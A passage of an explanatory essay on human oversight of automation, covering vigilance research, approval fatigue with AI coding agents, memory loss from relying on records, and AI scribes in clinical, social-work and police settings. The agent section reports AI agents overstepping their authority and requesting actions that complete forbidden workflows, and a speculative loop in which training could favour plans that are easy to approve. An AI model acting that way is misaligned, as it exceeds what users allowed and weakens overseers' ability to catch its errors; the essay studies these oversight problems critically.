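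Trouble would arise only from continuing to assume the old catch rate. The expected number of missed errors would then be 0.07 per 100, while the actual number would be about four times as high. These exact numbers are not a reliable guide to medical notes or legal drafts, where reviewers read for sense instead of looking for an object.

### Checking after someone else

People also tend to put less effort into a task they share than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether this happens with machines in *Lean back or lean in?*. They had 42 students look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where each student looked and for how long.

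One group of students looked for defects in pictures of boards alone, while the other received pictures that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with its findings marked in red. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 pictures, then missed five in the last 80. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, compared with 3.3 for students working after the robot.

The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much of each picture they uncovered or how long they spent, so a manager who logged time on task would not have noticed a problem. They also gave similar ratings of their own effort, and both felt responsible for the result. Cymek and colleagues infer that the students who followed the robot looked at the pictures without paying full attention, but they did not measure mental effort.

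The evidence is fairly thin. Each student had only five chances to show the effect, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would roughly double it, to just above the usual threshold of 0.05, though a one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance. The design also cannot separate social loafing from simple trust in the robot, since anyone who saw 240 perfectly marked pictures would learn that an unmarked board is probably clean.

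Students working with the robot still did better than students working alone, who caught about 80% of the defects. The robot found 91 of the 96 defects and the students found 3.3 more, so together they caught about 98%, assuming that the students left the robot's correct marks in place. If the students working with the robot had been as attentive as those working alone, the pair would have caught about 99%. Sharing the check therefore more than doubled the number of missed defects, from about 0.8 to 1.7, although the overall catch rate still looked excellent.

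Experiments with pairs of people suggest that the second person checks less when the first is very reliable. In a document-checking experiment that Cymek describes, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In a simulated chemical plant, people who saw a very reliable partner's ratings cut back their own checks substantially, but people who checked second without seeing their partner's ratings did not.

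Cymek then tested pairs on a search task modelled on mammography. Second inspectors who saw the first inspector's marks searched for significantly less time, but they found as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs also found more targets than people working alone. Less effort therefore does not always worsen results, particularly when the marks show people where to look. But an AI tool that is usually right resembles the highly reliable partner, and reduced effort did lead to missed errors in the document and chemical experiments.

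### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation gives people a job they do badly. Designers often automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable. They automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, including watching the automation. But Bainbridge cited Mackworth's research as evidence that people cannot watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour.

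The obvious fixes don't solve the problem. An alarm can detect faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can require operators to keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She also advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the person checking the computer has been given "an impossible task". An organisation installs a computer because it makes a decision faster or better than a person, then asks a person to confirm that the decision was right. The person cannot repeat the computer's work in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to approve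 it.

She was writing about process plants, with some examples from aircraft, and drew on other people's experiments to make a conceptual argument. The last step of her argument doesn't always hold, because checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. A clerk who could never write a legal brief can still look up whether the cases it cites exist. Her argument is much stronger for tools such as risk scores, where the reviewer may have no separate way to reach the answer.

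Operators do not always settle into passive watching. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

### When is a check worth the time?

Some skipped checks are sensible. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where *p* is the tool's error rate, *d* is the chance that the check finds an error, *L* is the loss from an uncaught error and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose that a check takes 2 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and that an uncaught error takes 1,000 minutes to put right. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, the average check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8 minutes and is well worth making. If the tool is wrong 0.1% of the time, the average check saves 0.8 minutes and costs 2. The break-even error rate is *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*), which here is 0.25%.

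The worker doing the checking may have less reason to check, because much of the loss from an error can fall on patients, customers or another department. If the worker bears only a tenth of the loss, checking the 1% tool saves them 0.8 minutes on average but takes 2, and they would break even only at an error rate of 2.5%.

| Tool's error rate | Average saving per check, whole loss | Average saving per check, worker's share | Cost of check | Who gains from checking |
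|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | Organisation and worker |
| 1% | 8 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 2 minutes | Organisation only |
| 0.1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.08 minutes | 2 minutes | Neither |

With these numbers, skipping the check is justified when the tool is wrong less than 0.25% of the time. Between 0.25% and 2.5%, supervision fails because the organisation needs the checks but the worker has reason to skip them. Telling the worker to be more careful doesn't change that reason. Above 2.5%, a worker who skips checks has either misjudged the tool or stopped paying attention.

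People can easily misjudge how reliable a tool is. If it is wrong 1% of the time, someone who thoroughly checks 100 outputs has a 37% chance of finding no errors (0.99 to the power of 100), and could reasonably conclude that the tool is nearly perfect. Someone who has stopped checking learns even less, since they hear only about the errors that cause visible trouble. Occasional checks can therefore be worth making even below the break-even rate, to find out whether the tool has got worse, which is a benefit the formula leaves out.

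It also treats *d* as fixed, but tiredness, the rarity of errors and shared responsibility all reduce it. If they cut *d* from 0.8 to 0.1, the average check on the 1% tool saves only 1 minute, which is less than the check takes. The organisation should then either restore the quality of the check or abandon it, because a perfunctory check uses staff time and lets everyone else believe that somebody is looking for errors.

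People also shouldn't rely on the average error rate alone to decide whether to check a particular case. With the 0.1% tool, checking is worthwhile when an error would waste 10,000 minutes, because the expected saving is again 8 minutes. Minutes are a poor measure when someone could lose their life or liberty.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

People who use AI agents have to decide far more often whether to check. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, running commands and changing files, and it often has to ask the user's permission before taking a step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude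 Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove fatigue. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% overall. To measure how often users miss dangerous requests, researchers need requests they know are dangerous.

Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

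These figures probably make manual review look worse than it is in ordinary work. Anthropic published them while promoting an automated replacement for manual review. The testers were not working on their own code, so they stood to lose almost nothing from a bad command, and the formula predicts that such people will skip checks. The decline over a session may also be partly a selection effect, because people who approve without reading are more likely to reach 50 prompts. A developer protecting a real project would presumably catch more dangerous commands, but even at three times the testers' catch rate would still approve more than half of them.

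Inattention is part of the problem, but many prompts also give the user too little information to judge a request. Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that when a system asks only for approval or rejection, a user can respond without understanding anything about the agent's output. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) provide some data in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, for which they asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices, a request that would look harmless if the prompt named only the file and the recipient.

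With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests were unsafe, so the rarity of unsafe requests can't explain this. Another group saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps, and approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests. The fuller information also slightly reduced approvals of safe requests, from 91.7% to 87.5%, and raised the median decision time from 16.3 to 38.6 seconds.

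Careful approval of every step is hard to justify on those numbers. The fuller prompt caught another 22.5% of unsafe requests but took about 22 seconds longer per request. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, the extra time is worthwhile only when the average unsafe action does damage equal to more than about 27 hours of work. If one in 100 is unsafe, the threshold is just under three hours. This estimate ignores the harm from wrongly refusing safe requests, and each group had only 20 volunteers.

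Many users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and computer files and identifies problems with user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

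Software practitioners' accounts of their own habits fit the incentive account quite well. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They said that how closely they checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action, which correspond roughly to *p*, *L* and *c*. However, people may overstate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its authority.

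*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the broadest case against this kind of supervision. It argues that users of agents have to pursue their own goals and supervise at the same time, while the agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, so users fall back on quick judgements and approve by habit. It also argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because users lose the abilities that supervision requires over time.

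This position paper contains no new data and relies on existing sources, including older research on automation, interviews with developers, and individual complaints such as a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. The complaints show that some people find supervising agents tedious, but not how many errors those people miss. The claim that users must both work and supervise describes how the products operate and fits the 1993 experiment, in which people missed failures only when they had other tasks.

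Mitchell and colleagues also propose a speculative feedback loop. Developers may train and evaluate agents partly on users' approvals. If tired users approve any plan that sounds fluent, training could favour confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve, which would weaken supervision further. Each step is plausible, but the paper includes no measurements of the loop in a working product.

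People might adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. One argument against this is that a search engine gives people a document to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people fail to adapt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage data that suggest some adaptation. As Claude Code users gained experience, the share of sessions in which they approved everything automatically rose from about 20% to over 40%, but their rate of interrupting the agent also rose, from 5% to 9%. Some of them may have replaced step-by-step approval with monitoring. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

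*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that approving every step may soon be impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at points chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is. People do seem to engage more with larger decisions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many of those plans over matters of taste, so the 39% is evidence that they read plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one.

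## Does an automated record weaken the memory of the people who were there?

An automated record is a log, transcript, recording or note that a system makes without a person composing it. Someone who reviews a tool's advice can usually compare it with a scan, a file or an instrument, but someone who reviews an automated record often has only their own memory to compare it with. A nurse who reads an AI summary of last night's shift can spot a false entry if she remembers the night well enough. If having the record weakens her memory of the night, she will be less able to spot false entries.

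### Why people store memories elsewhere

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a file or device, to remember or think. In a 2016 review, Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert defined it as physical action that changes what a task demands of the mind in order to reduce mental effort. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* gives the examples of a phone reminder for a doctor's appointment and an alarm for a cake in the oven.

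The benefits of relying on an external record, known as cognitive offloading, usually outweigh the drawbacks. In Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, students typed lists of 20 unrelated words into a document, consulted it half a minute later, and reproduced nearly every word. *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) reports that offloading also narrows the differences between people, presumably because those with weak memories gain the most.

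People who rely on a record can remember less when they later have to manage without it. In Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, participants copied a pattern shown on a screen. When the researchers made it harder to look back at the original, participants looked less and copied less well, but they did better on a surprise memory test. In a third experiment, the researchers forced some participants to rely heavily on the original, but those who knew a test was coming avoided nearly all of the memory loss.

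### Saved or erased?

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner made this effect famous in 2011 with *Google Effects on Memory*. Participants typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed it would save the statements remembered fewer of them than those who believed it would erase them. Participants also tended to remember where to find a statement better than the statement itself.

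The replication failures the paper is known for concern a different experiment in it, which tested whether hard trivia questions make people think of the internet. Participants answered easy or hard questions and then named the colour of words on a screen. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colour of computer-related words such as "Google", as if those words were already on their minds.

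Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2018 and found no significant effect. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a public collection of replications, gives a p-value of 0.45 for their pooled data. Sparrow objected that the replication had shown each word repeatedly, used dated words and changed the accompanying memory task. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, responded to those objections with a new version and again found no effect. His data from 89 people were about five times more likely if the effect didn't exist than if it did.

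Neither replication included the experiments on saved and erased statements. Researchers who later repeated those experiments found that participants remembered saved statements less well than erased ones only when they had reason to trust the saving process.

*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), a meta-analysis of 35 comparisons, reports a moderate average effect. That average is weak evidence of how much saving information affects memory for it, because the paper mixes memory tests with measures of brain activity and of how clever people feel after using the internet, and one of its sources compares reading exams on screen and on paper.

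The third list in Magen and Tomer-Offen's experiments is better evidence. It had 48 words from eight categories, such as fruit, in random order. All the students typed the list, but only half knew in advance that they would have to recall the words without it. The other half expected to have it, as they had with the first two lists, and they recalled far fewer words than the students who knew.

Both groups then took a recognition test that mixed the 48 words with 48 new ones. Students who had expected to lose the list recognised 85% of its words and wrongly accepted 11% of the new ones. Students who had trusted the list recognised 68% and wrongly accepted 20%. A second experiment gave almost the same figures. Trusting a record therefore made people more likely to forget what had been there and to accept things that hadn't, and both errors matter to a reviewer.

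### When someone secretly alters the record

People in those experiments lost the record altogether, whereas at work they usually still have it and the danger is that it is wrong. Risko's group at the University of Waterloo tested whether people can tell when a record they have relied on is wrong. Their experiments are the closest laboratory equivalent to reviewing such a record.

In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (2019), Risko, Kelly and colleagues had 72 students listen to lists of about 20 unrelated words, one every four seconds, and type them into a file. The researchers then switched off the screen for 30 seconds while the students counted backwards by sevens. When the screen came back on, the students wrote down the words they had heard, consulting the file freely, and rated their confidence in each.

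Over the first three lists, students learned that they could trust the file. During the counting on the fourth, a researcher at another computer inserted an unrelated word at the top or in the middle of the list. The students were well placed to notice it, since they had typed every genuine word themselves less than a minute earlier.

All 72 students wrote down the inserted word, but 19 of them gave it a confidence rating of zero, so they had apparently copied it while believing it was wrong. For most of those 19, the word was at the top of the list. When it was in the middle, average confidence in it was 79%, compared with about 90% for genuine words.

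The researchers then asked increasingly pointed questions. When asked whether anything had stood out in the final list, 86% of students with a word inserted in the middle showed no sign of having noticed it. Finally, the researchers said they might have added a word and asked students which it was. Only 28% of students with the word in the middle picked correctly, compared with 53% of those with it at the top. Guessing would have been right about 5% of the time, so the students had some memory of the difference, but often too little to identify the false entry even when they were looking for it.

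Two more experiments tested whether the false word entered people's own memories. In one, 40 students used the altered file as before, then had to say without it which words had been on the final list. They said the inserted word had been on the list 60% of the time, compared with 66% for genuine words, a difference that could be due to chance. For new words, the figure was only 2.5%.

Some of this may be confusion about where the word came from. The students had just copied the word onto paper, so they were right that they had seen it recently and wrong only about having heard it. They made a similar mistake with genuine words from the previous list, attributing 40% of them to the final list. Such confusion still matters for a witness or a nurse, because someone who has read a false entry in a log may later be unable to say whether they saw the event or read about it.

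In the last experiment, with 120 students, the false memory was weaker. Without the file, the students accepted the inserted word just under half the time and genuine words 70% of the time. With the file in front of them, they accepted the inserted word about 78% of the time, mostly with full confidence.

The students' trust was reasonable given what they knew. If you typed a list yourself a minute ago and find a word in it, by far the most likely explanation is that you typed it. Following a very accurate tool can be reasonable in the same way. The experiments show that after relying on a record, people have little basis for contradicting it on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

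### What helps people notice?

Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, tried two changes. In the first, the researchers revealed after the fourth list which word they had inserted, then gave participants a fifth list and tampered with that too. In the second, they warned participants before the fourth list that they would not get their file back, but then returned it with an extra word in the middle.

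| Experiment | Condition | Accepted the inserted word | Accepted the genuine word before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 students, rating each word | Before learning of the tampering | 94% | 100% |
| | After learning of it | 72% | 100% |
| 80 people online, recalling words | Before learning of the tampering | 78% | 93% |
| | After learning of it | 41% | 90% |
| 160 people online, recalling words | Expected to keep the file | 66% | 94% |
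| | Expected to lose the file | 44% | 91% |

The two online experiments are stronger tests than the first experiment, which was done with students. Almost every correct answer in the student experiment was "yes", so people could fall into the habit of agreeing. Online, participants had to type out each word, and the instructions told them to leave out any they thought they had not seen. A parallel group of 80 who never learned of the tampering accepted the inserted word about as often on the fifth list (58%) as on the fourth (65%).

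Participants warned that they would lose the file accepted the false word a third less often than the others. When asked to name the inserted word, 75% of the warned group chose correctly, compared with 54% of the others. They accepted the genuine neighbouring word about as often as the others did, so they had become better at telling the two words apart rather than suspicious of everything.

Pereira and colleagues think the warned group probably put more effort into remembering the list, but they also suggest that getting the file back unexpectedly may have made people wary of it. One of their results counts slightly against this second explanation. When asked whether somebody had inserted a word, the warned group said yes only a little more often (66% against 58%), a difference that could be chance.

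Neither change solved the problem. Even people who had just learned that the researchers had tampered with their file accepted the next false word 41% of the time. They knew the record could be wrong, but they couldn't recall what they had never properly committed to memory.

These experiments also tested only additions. Omissions from a record may be harder to catch, because there is no unfamiliar entry to notice and the reader has to remember the missing event unprompted.

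### Photographs and recordings

Photographing an event can weaken memory of it too. In a study the psychologist Linda Henkel published in 2014, students on a museum tour photographed some objects and only looked at others. The next day they remembered fewer of the photographed objects and fewer details about them. When students zoomed in on part of an object, their memory of it was not impaired, even for the parts outside the frame.

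Offloading can only be part of the explanation. Benjamin Storm, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, has also found that taking photos with a phone can make an experience harder to remember. In 2018, he and Julia Soares reported that this happened even when participants did not expect to keep the photos. People who know that a photo will disappear have no reason to rely on it, so handling the camera probably distracted them or made them feel they had already taken the object in.

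The effect can also reverse. Alixandra Barasch and colleagues let people choose freely what to photograph while they listened to an audio guide. These people recognised more of what they had seen than people without cameras, but remembered less of what they had heard. The results may differ from Henkel's because she told her students which objects to photograph, whereas choosing a picture makes people look.

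People don't have to operate an automatic recorder or choose what it records, so it should distract them less than a handheld camera. But it also gives them no reason to look more closely. This makes the photo experiments a poor guide to how a ceiling camera or transcription tool affects the memory of the people in the room.

### Police officers and their footage

Body-worn cameras are a closer case, because they run while an officer does other things. They have also led to a dispute over whether officers should watch the footage before writing their account. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing organisation, recommended in 2014 that officers be allowed to watch it first, partly on the grounds that their statements would be more accurate. Civil-rights groups want officers to write their account before watching the footage.

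Experiments support the claim that reviewing footage makes people's accounts more accurate. Donald Dawes and colleagues (2015) had officers write reports after stressful simulated incidents, then watch their footage and correct what they had written. The corrected reports contained fewer errors. In a 2020 experiment by Daniel Adams, Helen Paterson and Hamish MacDougall, students wearing chest cameras watched a theft in virtual reality, and those who later reviewed their footage revised their statements to match it more closely.

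A statement that matches the footage is not necessarily a better account of the event. A chest camera doesn't record what the officer felt or where the officer was looking, and it may record things the officer never noticed. If researchers score accounts against the video, watching the video is bound to improve the score. The difference between what the camera recorded and what the officer perceived matters in American courts, which judge an officer's use of force from the perspective of a reasonable officer at the scene. An honest mistake about what was in a suspect's hand is therefore evidence, and an officer who watches the video before giving a statement may correct the mistake without realising.

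If the officer watches the footage before writing an account, the account also can no longer serve as a check on the footage. Investigators can look into differences between the footage and an account written beforehand, but agreement proves very little when the officer watched first. The altered-record experiments suggest that the officer may not be able to restore this check later by trying to recall what they knew before watching.

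The experiments here vary only when, or whether, people see the footage, so they don't show whether wearing a camera itself weakens an officer's memory. To test that, researchers would have to compare officers who know they are recording with officers who know they aren't.

### Notes written by AI

AI note-takers write notes as well as store them. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, Xinyue Chen and colleagues (2025) had 30 people take notes on lecture videos with three levels of AI help. The lowest level provided a live transcript, the middle level provided running summaries to work from, and the highest provided structured notes written by the AI. On a test afterwards, participants scored best with the summaries and worst with the AI-written notes, which they preferred.

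People remembered more with the summaries than with the transcript alone, so more automated help does not always mean worse memory. The summaries may have saved effort that people could put into understanding. The experiment was small and had no group without AI, so it can't show whether people would have remembered more with pen and paper.

In a larger experiment in English schools, Pia Kreijkes and colleagues (2025) had 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 study two texts using a chatbot, notes or both, and tested them three days later. Pupils understood and remembered more when they took notes, with or without the chatbot, than when they used only the chatbot. Again, most preferred the chatbot. Since notes also helped when pupils had the AI, the problem seems to come more from what people stop doing when they have a tool than from the tool itself.

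People may hardly know what is in a document that carries their name if AI wrote it. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked people to write short essays and then quote a sentence from them. Of the 18 who had used ChatGPT, 15 could not quote one correctly, compared with two of the 18 who wrote unaided. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT damaged their memories, because they could hardly have remembered sentences they had not composed. But a clinician who signs an AI-drafted note may likewise have little memory of what it says.

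A meeting differs from a lecture or a school text because people in it speak, argue and make decisions, all of which help memory. They may remember their own part well regardless of the software, but they might remember less of what others said while they were waiting to speak.

### What the record gives back

Saving information can make it easier to learn something new. Storm and Sean Stone had students study two files of words, one after the other. Students remembered the second file better if they saved the first before opening it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, the benefit vanished when students thought the saved file might not be there later. They apparently had to trust the record before they could stop holding its contents in mind, so the benefit and the risk both come from that trust.

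People relying on memory also make many errors that a record would prevent. In the largest experiment by Risko and colleagues, students accepted 98% of genuine words when they had the file and 70% when they didn't. On a list of 19 genuine words and one false one, a student with the altered file would wrongly reject about 0.4 genuine words and accept the false one 78% of the time, an average of about 1.2 errors. Without the file, the student would miss 5.7 genuine words and hardly ever accept the false one.

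On these figures, a record with a false entry still produces only about a fifth as many errors as memory alone. The comparison somewhat overstates the file's advantage, because students took the second test later, after relying on the file, and had to separate the final list from earlier ones. It also counts every error equally, although one invented entry in a medical or legal record can do more damage than several forgotten details.

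An organisation would be unwise to give up accurate records so that its staff remember more. The harder problem is making sure staff still remember enough to catch the worst mistakes in those records.

### From word lists to months of work

Laboratory experiments give strong evidence that people who expect to have a list remember less of it and then struggle to spot a false entry. None of these experiments tested memory beyond a few days. Risko and colleagues expect people to be even more vulnerable after months or years, because faded memories leave less to compare with the record. That is plausible, but real events have a structure that random words lack. A ward sister who remembered little else about a shift might still notice an entry about a patient who had gone home the day before, because it would make no sense.

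The participants also made their own records. Typing a word helps people remember it, so someone whose software writes everything down may remember less than these students did. But offloading depends on expecting to use the record. A care worker who never opens the automated log, or barely knows it exists, has no reason to remember less because of it. The effect in the workplace probably depends on how often people go back to the record, and none of these experiments measured that.

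The most speculative inference is that relying on an automated record might make staff worse at noticing patterns. Supervisors often notice trouble by connecting small events over weeks, such as several falls on one colleague's shifts. Magen and Tomer-Offen found that students who trusted their list forgot words, recalled fewer of its categories, and were less likely to group related words together. In earlier experiments by Xinyi Lu and colleagues, which used shorter lists on a single theme, memory for the theme survived when people relied on the list. If the newer result carried over to a hospital ward, staff who relied on a log would lose some of their sense of which events belong together, and would find a pattern in the log only if somebody thought to search for it. But learning eight categories of words in a few minutes is very different from working on a ward for a year, so for now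 the effect still needs to be studied in workplaces.

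## What goes wrong when the record is trusted over people?

A nurse who doubts an automated note can compare it with her memory of the shift, but a manager who wasn't there can't. Managers, inspectors and courts mostly review the record of an event, so they can check whether an entry makes sense and agrees with other entries, but not whether it is true. If the software left out a patient's remark about chest pain, the note will still make sense to them.

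Handwritten records also have gaps, but their writers chose what to include and may remember what they left out if asked. When software drafts the record and the person who was there only skims it, no person has chosen what to include. If the memory experiments carry over to real work, there may also be nobody who remembers enough to say what is missing.

### Clinical notes

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the clinician's note from it. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Elham Asgari and colleagues had clinicians compare 450 AI-written notes with the transcripts. They found invented content in about 1.5% of the sentences in the notes, while about 3.5% of the sentences in the transcripts held relevant information that the notes left out.

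Those rates work out to roughly 0.4 inventions and 3.8 omissions per note. The clinicians thought 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, so the average note had about 0.2 serious inventions and 0.6 serious omissions. The figures pool 18 experiments with different prompts, and the best versions made fewer serious errors than earlier studies had found in notes written by people. The team included staff of a company that makes a scribe.

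Other estimates vary a good deal. *Beyond human ears* gives invention rates of around 1–3% but warns that some studies count only false statements, while others include omissions and inconsistencies. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products, and all of them left something out at least once. However, omissions are also very common in existing intensive-care documentation, according to *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*.

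Some omissions happen because a microphone can't pick up unspoken information, such as a wince or the label on a box of tablets. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that also used video of simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong. Only ten were omissions, and the other 36 were incorrect entries. In one, it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies, which a later reader would have no reason to question.

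The researchers in that experiment could compare the scribe's output with a reference record. Hospitals often rely on clinicians' own ratings instead. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for omissions, inventions and other errors. Physicians can report an omission only if they remember what is missing, so this method probably undercounts omissions.

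The same project used a figure from the vendor to measure how much of the text physicians edited. That is a poor measure of how carefully they checked it, because a physician can rewrite half a note for style and leave a wrong dose in it. A better test is to put known errors into drafts. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Joshua Biro and colleagues did this with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Twenty primary care physicians handled 18 messages in a simulation, four of which had faulty drafts. On average, they missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Physicians may do better with notes of consultations they have just held.

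People checking an AI-written record will catch some errors more easily than others. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch-speaking clinic, describes a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care, which anyone would catch. The same clinic once found advice to continue chemotherapy in a cardiology draft after a patient talked about having had cancer. That error is more dangerous because it looks like something a doctor might write, and the next doctor could take it for a real recommendation.

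The benefits are real, but their size is uncertain. The cardiology clinic reported that documentation time per visit fell by about 30% and that its doctors made more eye contact with patients. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* summarises early studies that found less after-hours work and less short-term burnout. A randomised trial of 238 physicians, published by Paul Lukac and colleagues in 2025, found smaller gains. One scribe cut note-writing time by about 10% relative to a control group, and the other made no clear difference.

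*For the record* reports that AI-drafted notes also tend to score well for organisation and thoroughness, and reviewers often prefer them. But a reviewer can judge whether a note is well organised without knowing anything about the consultation. A hospital that audits notes this way could see its quality scores rise while the notes become less accurate.

### Social work

In social work, a record may follow a child for years and reach people who have never met the family. CARE (2026), a Christian policy charity, cites the Ada Lovelace Institute's figure that 85 local authorities now use AI transcription in social care. The institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, interviewed 39 social workers with experience of the tools across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland for its study *Scribe and prejudice?*. The interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025, according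 to CASCAIDr (2026), a social-care advice organisation.

Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that almost all of the social workers said the tools brought meaningful benefits. They spent less time on administration and had a better work-life balance, and some thought their relationships with the people they supported had improved. In *Scribe and prejudice* (2026), Imogen Parker of the institute argues that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people in their care, which is a serious argument for using them in an overstretched service.

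The institute also found inaccuracies that could do harm. CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. A supervisor who reads such a warning will probably act on it, and the family will at least have a chance to object. But if the tool omits a child's remark about being afraid at home, the supervisor has nothing to act on.

*Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that social workers disagreed widely about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight. Employers nevertheless held them fully accountable for the results, often without adequate training or guidance. The institute found that local authorities' evaluations concentrated on efficiency, and called them "limited and light-touch" (quoted in Local Government Lawyer, *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*). If an authority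 measures only time saved, social workers who sign every draft without reading it will appear to perform best.

Interviews can't produce an error rate, and social workers can't describe errors they never noticed. Their disagreement about accuracy might mean that some tools work better or that some people check more carefully.

### Police reports

Draft One, from the body-camera company Axon, writes a police report from the audio of an officer's camera. The officer fills in missing details, edits the draft and signs it. Prosecutors then use the report to decide whether to charge someone, often before anybody has watched the footage. Much of what the officer saw and believed will not be in the audio.

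The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, found in 2025 that Draft One keeps neither its first draft nor the edited versions. Once the officer copies the text into the department's own report system, EFF says, it is often impossible to tell which words came from the officer. If an officer later disowns a false sentence in court and blames the software, the defence has no draft to check that explanation against.

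*Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* reports that, according to an Axon product manager, the company doesn't store the original draft "by design", because it wants to avoid "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The worry is reasonable, since lawyers could spend hours arguing over trivial edits. But a court could limit those arguments if the draft were kept, and it can't review a draft that wasn't saved.

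In September 2024, the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, which includes Seattle, told police it would not accept report narratives written with AI. It had seen one otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene. The office did not rule out accepting AI-assisted reports once the technology improved.

Utah passed a law in 2025 requiring police to disclose when they have used generative AI in a report and to certify that they have checked it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also requires disclosure and a signed confirmation of review, but it goes further by making the agency keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the tool and which footage it drew on. The public may still never see the drafts because, as EFF points out, California exempts police narrative reports from public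 disclosure, so the law should mainly help defendants and courts.

The evidence that AI drafts save police officers time is weaker than vendors' claims. *No man's hand*, a 2024 paper by Ian Adams and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Officers with AI drafts finished their reports no faster than officers without them. A sergeant in Heber City, Utah, where police were testing similar software, estimated that it saved him six to eight hours a week. His department had also received a draft in which an officer turned into a frog, because a Disney film was playing in the background. The controlled trial is better evidence than the sergeant's estimate, though the time saved may vary with the length of officers' reports and how fast they type.

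### Horizon

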